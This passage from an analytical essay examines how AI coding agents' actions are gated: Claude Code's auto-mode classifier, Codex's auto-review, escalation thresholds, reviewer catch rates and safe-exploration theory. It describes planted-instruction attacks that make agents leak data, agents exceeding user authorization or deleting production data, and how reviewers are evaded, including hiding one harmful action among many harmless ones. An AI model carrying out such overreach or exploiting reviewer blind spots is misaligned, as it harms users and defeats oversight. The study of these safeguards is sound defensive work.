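This fallback fails when no safer route exists or when the agent is told too little about the denial to find one. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". Codex gives its agent the reviewer's rationale. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal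 use, the agent went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

### Previewing the action

A preview shows the expected effects of a proposed action without carrying it out. Many command-line tools have a "dry run" option that prints the files a command would delete. If the cleanup script had one, the guard could check whether the release folder was on the printed list.

Trofimov and Novikov give an example of what a preview can prevent. An agent has €1,500 to book a trip, and to save time it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they are €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If both sellers had offered a read-only quote, the agent could have added up the prices before buying anything. Holds that expire unless the buyer confirms them would also have worked.

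Both remedies need the tool's support, since an agent can't make somebody else's booking service simulate a sale. None of MCP's four labels covers quotes, holds or dry runs, so an agent has to learn separately which of these each tool offers. Some actions can't be previewed. In a negotiation, for example, the only way to learn how the other side will react to an offer is to make it.

A preview can also go out of date. If the other team edits the settings file after the dry run, the cleanup script may delete folders that weren't in the preview.

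Even without a preview, the system can sometimes check what an action would put at risk. When a command could discard unsaved changes to a code repository, Claude Code checks whether there are any and shows the classifier the result. The command does nothing in a repository without unsaved changes, but it could otherwise destroy a day's work.

### Containing or undoing the damage

A sandbox lets an unpredictable action run but limits what the action can reach. This makes the worst plausible outcome less bad, which lowers the upper estimate U(a, c) without improving the prediction.

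OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes the default limits when Codex works on a code repository. Commands can write inside the project, except in a few protected folders, and can read most of the computer, but they have no network access. Read access is broad because programs that build software need files from outside the project, but it may also let commands read sensitive files. Cutting off the network blocks uploads of stolen data as well as legitimate downloads. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do harm inside these limits, for example by changing project files that other programs rely on.

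A sandbox is little help when the action is meant to change something outside it. The engineer could preview the cleanup script's effects by running it on a copy of the server's disk, but that wouldn't free any space on the real disk.

The other approach is to let the action take effect and keep a way to reverse it. Claude Code allows edits to project files without review, partly because version control lets the user inspect them afterwards. On the build server, the agent could move the old folders to another disk instead of deleting them. That would free the space, and anyone could restore the folders as long as the copies existed.

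Undoing an action is harder when it involves an outside service. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice and gets no acknowledgment. If it issues a refund without checking, and the payment never went through, the refund is a new mistake.

Other people may also respond to an action before the agent can undo it. In another of their cases, a supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws, and the withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier has done. Likewise, deleting a message doesn't undo what someone did after reading it. The only general protection is to control when outsiders can see the effect, for instance by holding an email for ten minutes before sending it.

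### Asking a model or a person

A model reviewer receives the proposed action, part of the conversation and a written policy, and it approves or denies the action. Each review requires a model call and adds a short delay. The reviewer can make mistakes, and it can base its decision only on the information it is given.

Anthropic and OpenAI give their reviewers different information. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain text planted by an attacker. Anthropic accepts that this leaves the classifier unable to check some actions. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent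 looked up the name or made it up.

Codex's reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks to fill gaps, though OpenAI says it rarely does. Such checks suit an ambiguous action like the cleanup script, but reading more files exposes the reviewer to more text that could mislead it.

A person may know things that aren't recorded in any file, such as that a colleague has another copy of last month's release. But people are slow, they aren't always available, and they read requests less carefully as they get more of them.

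Codex and Claude Code both try to keep a person's approval narrow. When a Codex user overrides a denial, the approval covers one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again and can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. In Claude Code, a user's message clears a block only if it names the action and whatever makes it dangerous. Anthropic's example is a force push, which can overwrite the history of a shared branch. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because the user has to say which branch.

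### Cisco's two thresholds

A system with several fallbacks needs a rule for choosing among them. In *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025) of Cisco propose a rule for when to involve a person.

In their design, an agent submits a task, and a language model acting as a judge writes a temporary set of permissions for it. The judge also reports two numbers. R is the task's risk, which in their examples is the highest risk score of any tool the task needs. The other number, v, is the judge's uncertainty about the permissions it has just written, from 0 to 1. The system sends the request to a human security officer if

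R > θ_risk or v > θ_uncertainty

and otherwise approves it automatically. The examples set the risk threshold at 8.0 out of 10 and the uncertainty threshold at 0.6.

In the first example, a security agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its traffic to a sandbox for analysis, and set up a replacement from a backup. The firewall tool has a risk score of 9.5 and the backup tool 7.0, so R is 9.5. The situation is new and complex, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. Both R and the uncertainty exceed their thresholds. An analyst reads the plan and approves it once, and the agent receives permissions that expire after, say, ten minutes.

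In the second example, a business agent tries to read the day's sales leads and post a count to a Slack channel. The two tools score 3.0 and 2.0, so R is 3.0. The request is routine and v is 0.10, so the system approves it without involving anyone.

Neither example shows what the uncertainty threshold adds, because a rule based on risk alone would have made the same decisions. A more useful test is a task with low risk and high uncertainty, such as the sales task if it had R = 3.0 and v = 0.75. The rule would send it to a person, even though the permissions cover only tools with scores of 3.0 or less. If those scores are right, little harm can result even when the judge is very uncertain. The break-even formula would tolerate more uncertainty when less is at stake, but this rule applies the same 0.6 threshold to tasks with risk scores of 1 and 7.9.

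The proposal also depends on a list, because every tool needs a risk score. A company can take the scores from its equipment inventory or data classification labels, or assign them by hand. Fleming and colleagues stress that the scores must be accurate. A list of tools is shorter than a list of actions but cruder, because the cleanup script would get the same score as any other shell command, whatever it deletes.

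The paper reports no experiment, and its numbers are illustrations. It leaves open how to calibrate v to reflect how often the judge is wrong. One suggestion is to run the judge several times on the same request and measure how much its plans differ. Until someone calibrates v, the 0.6 threshold has no fixed meaning. If the judge reported an uncertainty of 0.10 for requests it gets wrong a third of the time, the low-risk ones would all pass.

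### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode combines most of these fallbacks. According to Anthropic's documentation, a typical action goes through these steps:

1. If it matches one of the user's own rules, that rule decides whether Claude Code allows it, denies it or asks. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow rules.
2. If it only reads, or edits files in the project, it runs. Certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
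3. Anything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and keeps working.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Claude Code's auto mode denies actions by default under some kinds of uncertainty but not others. Its classifier blocks a recursive forced delete if it can't determine the target, and Claude Code denies any action if the review fails to produce a verdict. But if the classifier can't determine whether a repository is public, it doesn't block an upload for that reason alone and judges the content under its other rules. Uploads and deletes seem to be treated differently because developers upload code all the time, while a mistaken deletion may be permanent.

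Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organizations with special settings for health data, which still start with manual approval. Anthropic has also begun moving the review to its own servers, as part of the agent's ordinary requests to the model.

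### Auto-review in Codex

Codex's reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as network access or edits outside the permitted folders, and some calls to outside tools. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says a tool labelled destructive always requires approval, even if it is also labelled read-only.

Trębacz and colleagues give a full breakdown of their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

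| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Only three of the 720 requests reached the user, 240 times fewer than with manual approval (OpenAI says roughly 200).

This is encouraging, but the snapshot doesn't measure how well the fallbacks handle unpredictable actions. The 720 actions went to review because they crossed a boundary, and many may have been easy to predict. For example, Trębacz and colleagues mention a command that fetches Google's home page as the sort of request that needs authorization. The snapshot also doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions did harm, and seven denials are too few to say much about how often agents recover.

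Codex also limits repeated denials, ending the agent's current turn after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The snapshot's denial rate was about 1%, or one in every 100 reviews, so ten in 50 would suggest that something had gone wrong. Claude Code's limit of 20 denials covers the whole session. OpenAI released a new version of auto-review around the start of August, according to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement, so the Codex details may have changed.

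### The lists that remain

Both designs still contain lists:

| Purpose of the list | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Built-in tools that can't change anything, and users' narrow allow rules | Users' rules for commands that begin with certain words |
| Places where the agent can write | The project folder, minus protected files | Named folders, minus protected ones |
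| Trusted outside systems | Named repositories, domains and services | Named network destinations |
| Actions the reviewer should block | Detailed rules with exceptions | A written policy |

Several of these entries name places or organizations instead of actions. An entry for a project folder covers every edit inside it, including ones nobody anticipated. The configuration OpenAI published for its own staff adds just one folder, "development", to the places where Codex can write.

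The list of trusted systems is closer to a traditional allowlist. By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the working folder and the remote repositories configured for it when the session starts. An organization adds its own repositories, storage and domains so that the classifier, in Anthropic's words, "stops blocking routine internal operations". The organization has to update the list when it starts using a new service.

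OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the boundary by adding narrow folders and precise command rules, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the same mundane requests forever. This also supports the objection, because these additions extend the allowlist.

But an incomplete list does less damage in these designs. A traditional allowlist blocks a harmless command it omits, whereas if Codex's rules omit the command, a reviewer looks at it and, going by OpenAI's snapshot, will probably approve it. The list therefore saves time, but whoever writes it doesn't have to anticipate everything the agent might need, which was the hard part of the enumeration problem.

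The block rules have the opposite weakness, because an omission can let a harmful action through. They also take work to maintain. Anthropic described more than 20 default block rules in March, and its documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of blocked action. Anthropic does this work once for all its users, who can add their own rules.

### When nobody is available to answer

Many people run agents overnight or as part of automated systems, with nobody available to answer a question. The designer then has to decide in advance what happens to an action that needs approval.

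The simplest response to an uncertain action is to deny it. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode denies every call that would normally prompt the user, so only actions that never need approval or that somebody approved beforehand can run. Anthropic recommends it for automated pipelines in which the operator defines in advance what the agent may do. This is an ordinary allowlist, so the objection to default deny holds when there is no reviewer. Recent versions of Claude Code do much the same in non-interactive runs unless the operator chooses another mode or provides another way to approve calls.

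An operator can instead start the run in auto mode, which keeps the model reviewer and removes only the final appeal to a person. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run in this mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, so the agent can finish the rest of a night's work when the blocks are false alarms. But Anthropic originally described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want, and such an agent can now keep trying, though each attempt still has to get past the classifier.

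Claude Code treats the most dangerous deletions separately, such as an attempt to delete the user's whole home folder. In auto mode, it shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds, it denies the command and tells the agent what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further such deletions immediately, until the user sends a new message.

In Codex, an operator can turn off approval requests. OpenAI notes that auto-review then has nothing to review, so the sandbox settings alone determine what the agent can do. With auto-review on, the reviewer keeps working while the user is away, but an agent that asks a question has to wait for an answer. Codex also distinguishes a denial from a review that timed out, and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

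Denying an unanswered request makes sense when the agent asks to delete a home folder, but less sense when it asks to clear a full disk before the nightly backup. An engineer who expects to be asleep could prepare by naming a cache the agent may delete or by giving it a second disk to move files to.

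## How good must a reviewer be for escalation to help?

Escalating an uncertain action to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches enough harm to justify the cost of the review.

### When review beats running and refusing

As before, let p be the probability that an action is harmful, B its benefit if it is harmless and L the loss if it is harmful. Suppose a review costs h, and the reviewer approves every harmless action but also lets through a share m of the harmful ones. On average, the three choices are worth:

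- Run: (1 − p)B − pL
- Refuse: 0
- Review: (1 − p)B − pmL − h

Running and reviewing bring the same benefit from harmless actions, so that term cancels when we compare them. Review prevents an expected loss of p(1 − m)L at a cost of h, so it beats running when

p > h / ((1 − m)L)

Review beats refusing when its value is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives B − h > p(B + mL), or

p < (B − h) / (B + mL)

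Below the lower limit, harm is too unlikely to be worth checking for. Above the upper limit, refusing is better because the reviewer would let through too much harm.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived a lower and an upper probability of disease and showed that testing is the best option between them. Here disease corresponds to harm, and treating the patient corresponds to refusing the action. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) note that a test with a real cost can be a bad choice even between those limits. They also found that doctors' intuitive thresholds for treating tuberculosis were 20–50%, while calculations gave about 2–3%. Operators who set an agent's thresholds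 by intuition could be wrong by a similar factor.

### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

To use the formulas, we need an estimate of m. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

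The testers also did worse as a session went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The table shows the values of p for which review is the best choice, using the cleanup script's figures of B = 10 and L = 10,000:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught | Range if a review costs 1 | Range if a review costs 2 |
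|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | None | None |
| Testers, overall | 13.6% | 0.07% to 0.10% | None |
| Testers, early in a session | 17% | 0.06% to 0.11% | None |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.01% to 0.8% | 0.02% to 0.7% |
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 0.01% to 90% | 0.02% to 80% |

With the average tester as reviewer, escalation is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is close to 0.1%, where running and refusing are equally good. If h were twice as large, escalation would never be worthwhile. In general, escalation can be worthwhile only if h is less than (1 − m)BL / (B + L). When L is much larger than B, this limit is close to (1 − m)B, so a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions is worth at most about 13.6% of the action's benefit.

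The table uses the same cost for both reviewers, and their catch rates come from one study. A model call is probably much cheaper than interrupting an engineer, which would favor the classifier further.

The cleanup script's 10% chance of deleting the release is far above the classifier's upper limit of 0.8%. A review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer caught at least 99.2% of harmful cases. An engineer who can open the settings file and see which folders it lists might achieve this. Being more careful would not help a reviewer who sees only the script's name.

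A mediocre reviewer is more useful when refusing also does damage. In the earlier example where refusing the script leaves the disk full, at a loss of 990, running it has about the same expected loss. Review by the average tester would reduce the expected loss to about 870, and review by the classifier to about 190. These figures include the 990 whenever the reviewer stops the script.

### Combining the classifier with a person

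A person might add little to the classifier. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved. Adding the testers' blocks to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Letting a person overrule the classifier could do serious damage, because testers approved 85% of the commands it blocked. But the testers saw ordinary prompts, which didn't tell them that a classifier had blocked the command. Someone who knew that would probably read the command more carefully, though the study didn't test this.

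### Limits of the study

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study, though it hired a research company to recruit the testers and record their decisions. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. Developers protecting their own code might catch more than 13.6%.

The fall from 17% to 5% could have more than one cause. People who had seen 50 prompts may have been tired, but they may also have been people who click through prompts quickly and so see more of them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

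The published results also don't include how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands. A reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a guard escalates an action because its effects are unclear.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

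These shares are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, and 60 in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and people working on production systems may have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm whoever reviewed the actions.

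### False blocks and ambiguous requests

A real reviewer also blocks some harmless actions. Let f be the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. Review is most useful at the break-even point between running and refusing, and when L is much larger than B, it is worthwhile there only if

(1 − m) − f > h / B (approximately)

Escalation helps only if the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, minus the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks, exceeds the cost of a review divided by the benefit. If the difference is zero or negative, even a free review isn't worth having.

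Trębacz and colleagues report figures for OpenAI's reviewer that easily meet this condition. It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example by transferring data unintentionally or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to steal secrets, upload data or run malicious code. On a harder monitoring benchmark, it objected to at least one action in 96.1% of cases. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If all of those were harmless, f is 0.9%, and the difference for overreaching agents is about 89 percentage points. But users may have approved some harmful requests, and OpenAI built the harmful cases because its own traffic contains too few.

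An outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, gave a less favorable result. It ran 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. Against an OpenAI model in Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. That is a reduction of about 69%, but some of it may be due to the sandbox, which full access removes. Against recent Claude models, no attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded with permission checks bypassed. We can therefore learn little from this result about how good the classifier is, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent.

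The results are much worse for ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in the spring with 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. Among the actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't. The request to free some disk space is ambiguous in much the same way as these prompts.

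By these figures, the classifier caught 29.7% of the harmful actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The difference is slightly negative, so for such requests, even a review that took no time or effort would not have helped if wrong decisions did as much harm as in the cleanup script case. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, and the benchmark contains only 160 actions that reached the classifier, so the current version may do better. Still, a guard that escalates uncertain actions will send its reviewer cases more like these than like the clearly dangerous commands in the tester study.

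The reviewer also can't catch actions that are never sent to it. In the same test, 36.8% of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Including these raised the miss rate to 81.0%. The miss rate was 92.9% for tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files, because agents that couldn't find the expected command-line tool often edited files instead.

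### What the reviewer can see

People may review actions poorly partly because prompts give them too little information. In 31 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied, a prompt that showed a command without its effects on files contributed to the damage.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better information helps. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks innocent, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

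Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another saw the user's original instructions, the earlier steps and a sentence describing their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Two other groups saw intermediate amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Median time |
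|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and a log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information improved the catch rate but increased false blocks and roughly doubled the review time. The better information still seems worthwhile. Suppose a review with the short description costs 1, and one with the consequence summary costs about 2 because it takes about twice as long. With B = 10 and L = 10,000, the first is worthwhile for p between about 0.04% and 0.15%, and the second for p between about 0.05% and 0.27%. The slower review is useful for riskier actions, the ones a strict default would otherwise refuse.

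Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the log and the consequence summary was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups approved seven of the 30 unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers even with the short description, probably partly because reviewing was their only task and half of the requests were unsafe. A developer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones has much less reason to be suspicious.

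A model reviewer can also benefit from seeing what a command does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each shell command in a sandbox, then gives a model a short report of what the command did to files and the network. If the model objects, Caper undoes the command and tells the agent why. Caper had the lowest rate of harmful outcomes among seven systems on two benchmarks. For the cleanup script, such a report would list the folders the script deleted from the sandbox copy, as long as the sandbox had the same settings file as the real server.

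### Too many reviews

So far m has been a fixed number, but for people it may depend on how much the system escalates. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability is 100% for the first 25 reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The guard allowed some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer was less tired and caught more of the rest.

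An attacker can exploit this by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when a strict guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to reach the same success rate.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed rate of fatigue, not from measurements of people. Anthropic's testers give some support for the decline, but they started at 17%, far from perfect. In the simulation, unlike in the formulas, every unnecessary escalation can make the reviewer worse at the next one. The extra questions about harmless tools that Yao and colleagues calculated for a stricter MCP default could have the same effect.

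Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who were asked about all 18 actions in a simulated day allowed 40.3% of those that went beyond the user's request. When a model filtered out eight harmless actions first, people allowed 46.1%. People who had written their own rules allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their "ask" rules sent back to them. Perhaps people trusted the system more when it had already screened the actions, but 18 actions may also be too few to cause fatigue. Participants may also have wanted some of the milder actions, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

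When reviewers' attention is limited, the guard should escalate the actions for which review would reduce expected loss the most. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that ranking cases this way is the best policy when review capacity is fixed. The ranking depends on good estimates of risk, which a guard lacks for unfamiliar actions.

Their experiment shows what can happen without such estimates. They trained a model to predict when the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon, and added a check that treats unfamiliar conditions as risky. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, the check flagged every case for review. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewer was perfect and had unlimited time. An agent's guard could also flag everything if an operator moves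 it to a new company where all the tools are unfamiliar.

### Plans and single requests

People can also review an agent's plan before it starts work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This could mean that they look at plans more critically or that plans give them more to disagree with.

Rejection rates alone don't show how good reviewers are, because the rates also depend on how many requests should be rejected. If one permission request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer who objects only to harm will reject 0.1% of all requests. A rate of 3% could therefore be too high, too low or about right, depending on which requests people reject.

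Plans probably give people more to disagree with. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction, approach and intended scope, while a request to run one command shows little of them. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous.

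There is also some evidence that people who review an agent's work carefully can still be careless about its permission requests. Of the developers in the survey who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or accessing the internet, without looking closely. The share was about the same among other developers (67%). In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.

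Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting the same danger in a plan for some people and in a permission request for others, then comparing how many in each group notice it and how many reject harmless versions. Tools that recorded why people say no would also help. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach.

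Even if people do read plans more carefully, a plan can't include what the agent hasn't found yet. An engineer might approve a plan to find and delete old build files, and the agent might discover the cleanup script only ten minutes later. But the engineer could use the plan to rule out any change to the release folder, and whoever reviews the script could then check whether it makes one.

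## Can the set of permitted actions grow without anyone listing it?

If an engineer approves one cleanup script and the agent finds a slightly different one the next day, somebody has to review that too. A system that could extend each decision to similar actions would need fewer reviews, and nobody would have to list what it permits. Researchers have worked out when this is possible, mostly in simpler settings than an agent with a command line.

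### Growing outward from known-safe actions

Safe exploration is the study of how a system can try new things without trying dangerous ones. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some settings help and others hurt, but similar settings tend to have similar effects, so the algorithm can start near settings known to be safe.

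SafeOpt assumes that each option x has an unknown safety score f(x) and is safe if the score is at least h. Trying an option gives a noisy measurement, from which the algorithm works out ℓ(x), the lowest score that is still plausible. It also needs a smoothness bound L, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance between two options. It then adds an untried option x′ to the safe set if, for some option x already in the set,

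ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. The test resembles the one for the auto-approved set, with a lowest plausible safety score in place of a highest plausible impact. The difference is that each trial can enlarge the set.

Suppose the agent on the build server wants to run more builds at once. The engineer requires at least 10 GB of free memory (h = 10) and knows that one more build uses at most 5 GB (L = 5). The only setting known to be safe is four builds. Running four leaves 41 GB free, and the measurement could be off by 1 GB, so the lowest plausible figure is 40. Ten builds must then leave at least 40 − 5 × 6 = 10 GB, which is just enough. The agent can now try ten, and so on:

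| Builds tried | Lowest plausible free memory | Most builds now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 GB | 10 |
| 10 | 27 GB | 13 |
| 13 | 19 GB | 14 |
| 14 | 16 GB | 15 |
| 15 | 13 GB | 15 |

Nobody listed the settings from five to fifteen builds. The steps get shorter as the memory runs down, because SafeOpt can infer little about nearby settings from a trial that only just passes. Suppose sixteen builds would leave 11 GB free. SafeOpt can't establish this, because even if it knew that fifteen builds leave exactly 14 GB, it could conclude only that sixteen leave at least 9 GB.

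Some safe options cannot be certified this way. Suppose the software gradually moves work to a second server above twenty builds, so that thirty builds would leave 40 GB free. The settings just below and above twenty are unsafe, and thirty is too far from fifteen for the smoothness bound to show that it is safe. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm can certify such an option from the same measurements and bound. Somebody has to add it to the starting set, which is therefore a short allowlist with at least one entry for each separate region of safe options.

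Sui and colleagues prove that, with a high probability chosen in advance, every option SafeOpt tries is safe, and that it eventually finds one close to the best it can reach. The proof assumes that the starting options are safe, that the score is as smooth as the algorithm requires, and that the measurement noise is bounded. They tested the method on film ratings, counting a recommendation as safe if the user rated it at or above the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which passed. An algorithm without the safety rule chose *So I Married an Axe Murderer* on its fourth try, which failed.

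The number of builds cleared depends heavily on L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this kind for adding a critical setting that someone has to choose. If the engineer had guessed 2 GB per build, the first trial would have cleared nineteen builds, which is too many. With a guess of 35 GB, the agent would never have been allowed more than four. Sui and colleagues mention a variant that drops L and relies only on the model's confidence intervals, but those also depend on a smoothness assumption.

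### Learning by asking for help

SafeOpt needs a safety score that it can measure before anything goes wrong. Free memory works well as a score because it shrinks gradually, but a deletion gives no such warning. Alternatively, the agent can ask a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many models of how the world might work. The agent selects the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%. It judges each plan by its worst result under any of these models, then picks the plan whose worst result is best. It defers to a mentor if every plan's worst result is worth nothing, and is also likely to defer if the mentor might do much better.

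Their main safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has described it in advance. The proof uses a model that matches reality until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking it into account and avoids the event. The agent's models must be rich enough to detect the event.

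The theorem limits the chance that the agent causes the event to at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gave the gloomy model. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%, while a β of 95% guarantees nothing because the limit is then above 1.

Over time, the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero, and it does at least as well as the mentor. So an agent can treat everything unprecedented as dangerous and still become independent. But Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long this takes. They also assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right, and computing the agent's choices is generally intractable. The agent is also cautious about good events that have never happened, so it largely depends on the mentor to cause them first.

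Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give explicit rates in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, the agent faces T situations in sequence. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent never observes these chances.

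Under the assumption of "local generalization," what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations, much as in SafeOpt.

Their first theorem is that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Suppose the situations fall into 10,000 groups, and the right action in one group says nothing about the right action in another. The agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, so it has to guess in at least 90% of the groups. If half of its guesses are wrong and each wrong guess has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is only about 1 in 77,000.

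The second theorem also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that isn't too complex. The agent tracks which rules fit the mentor's answers so far. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it always asks when the situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. As T grows, the agent's shortfall in safety compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the share of situations in which it asks.

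The rate is less encouraging. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of questions falls roughly in proportion to 1/T^(1/(4n+2)). Leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

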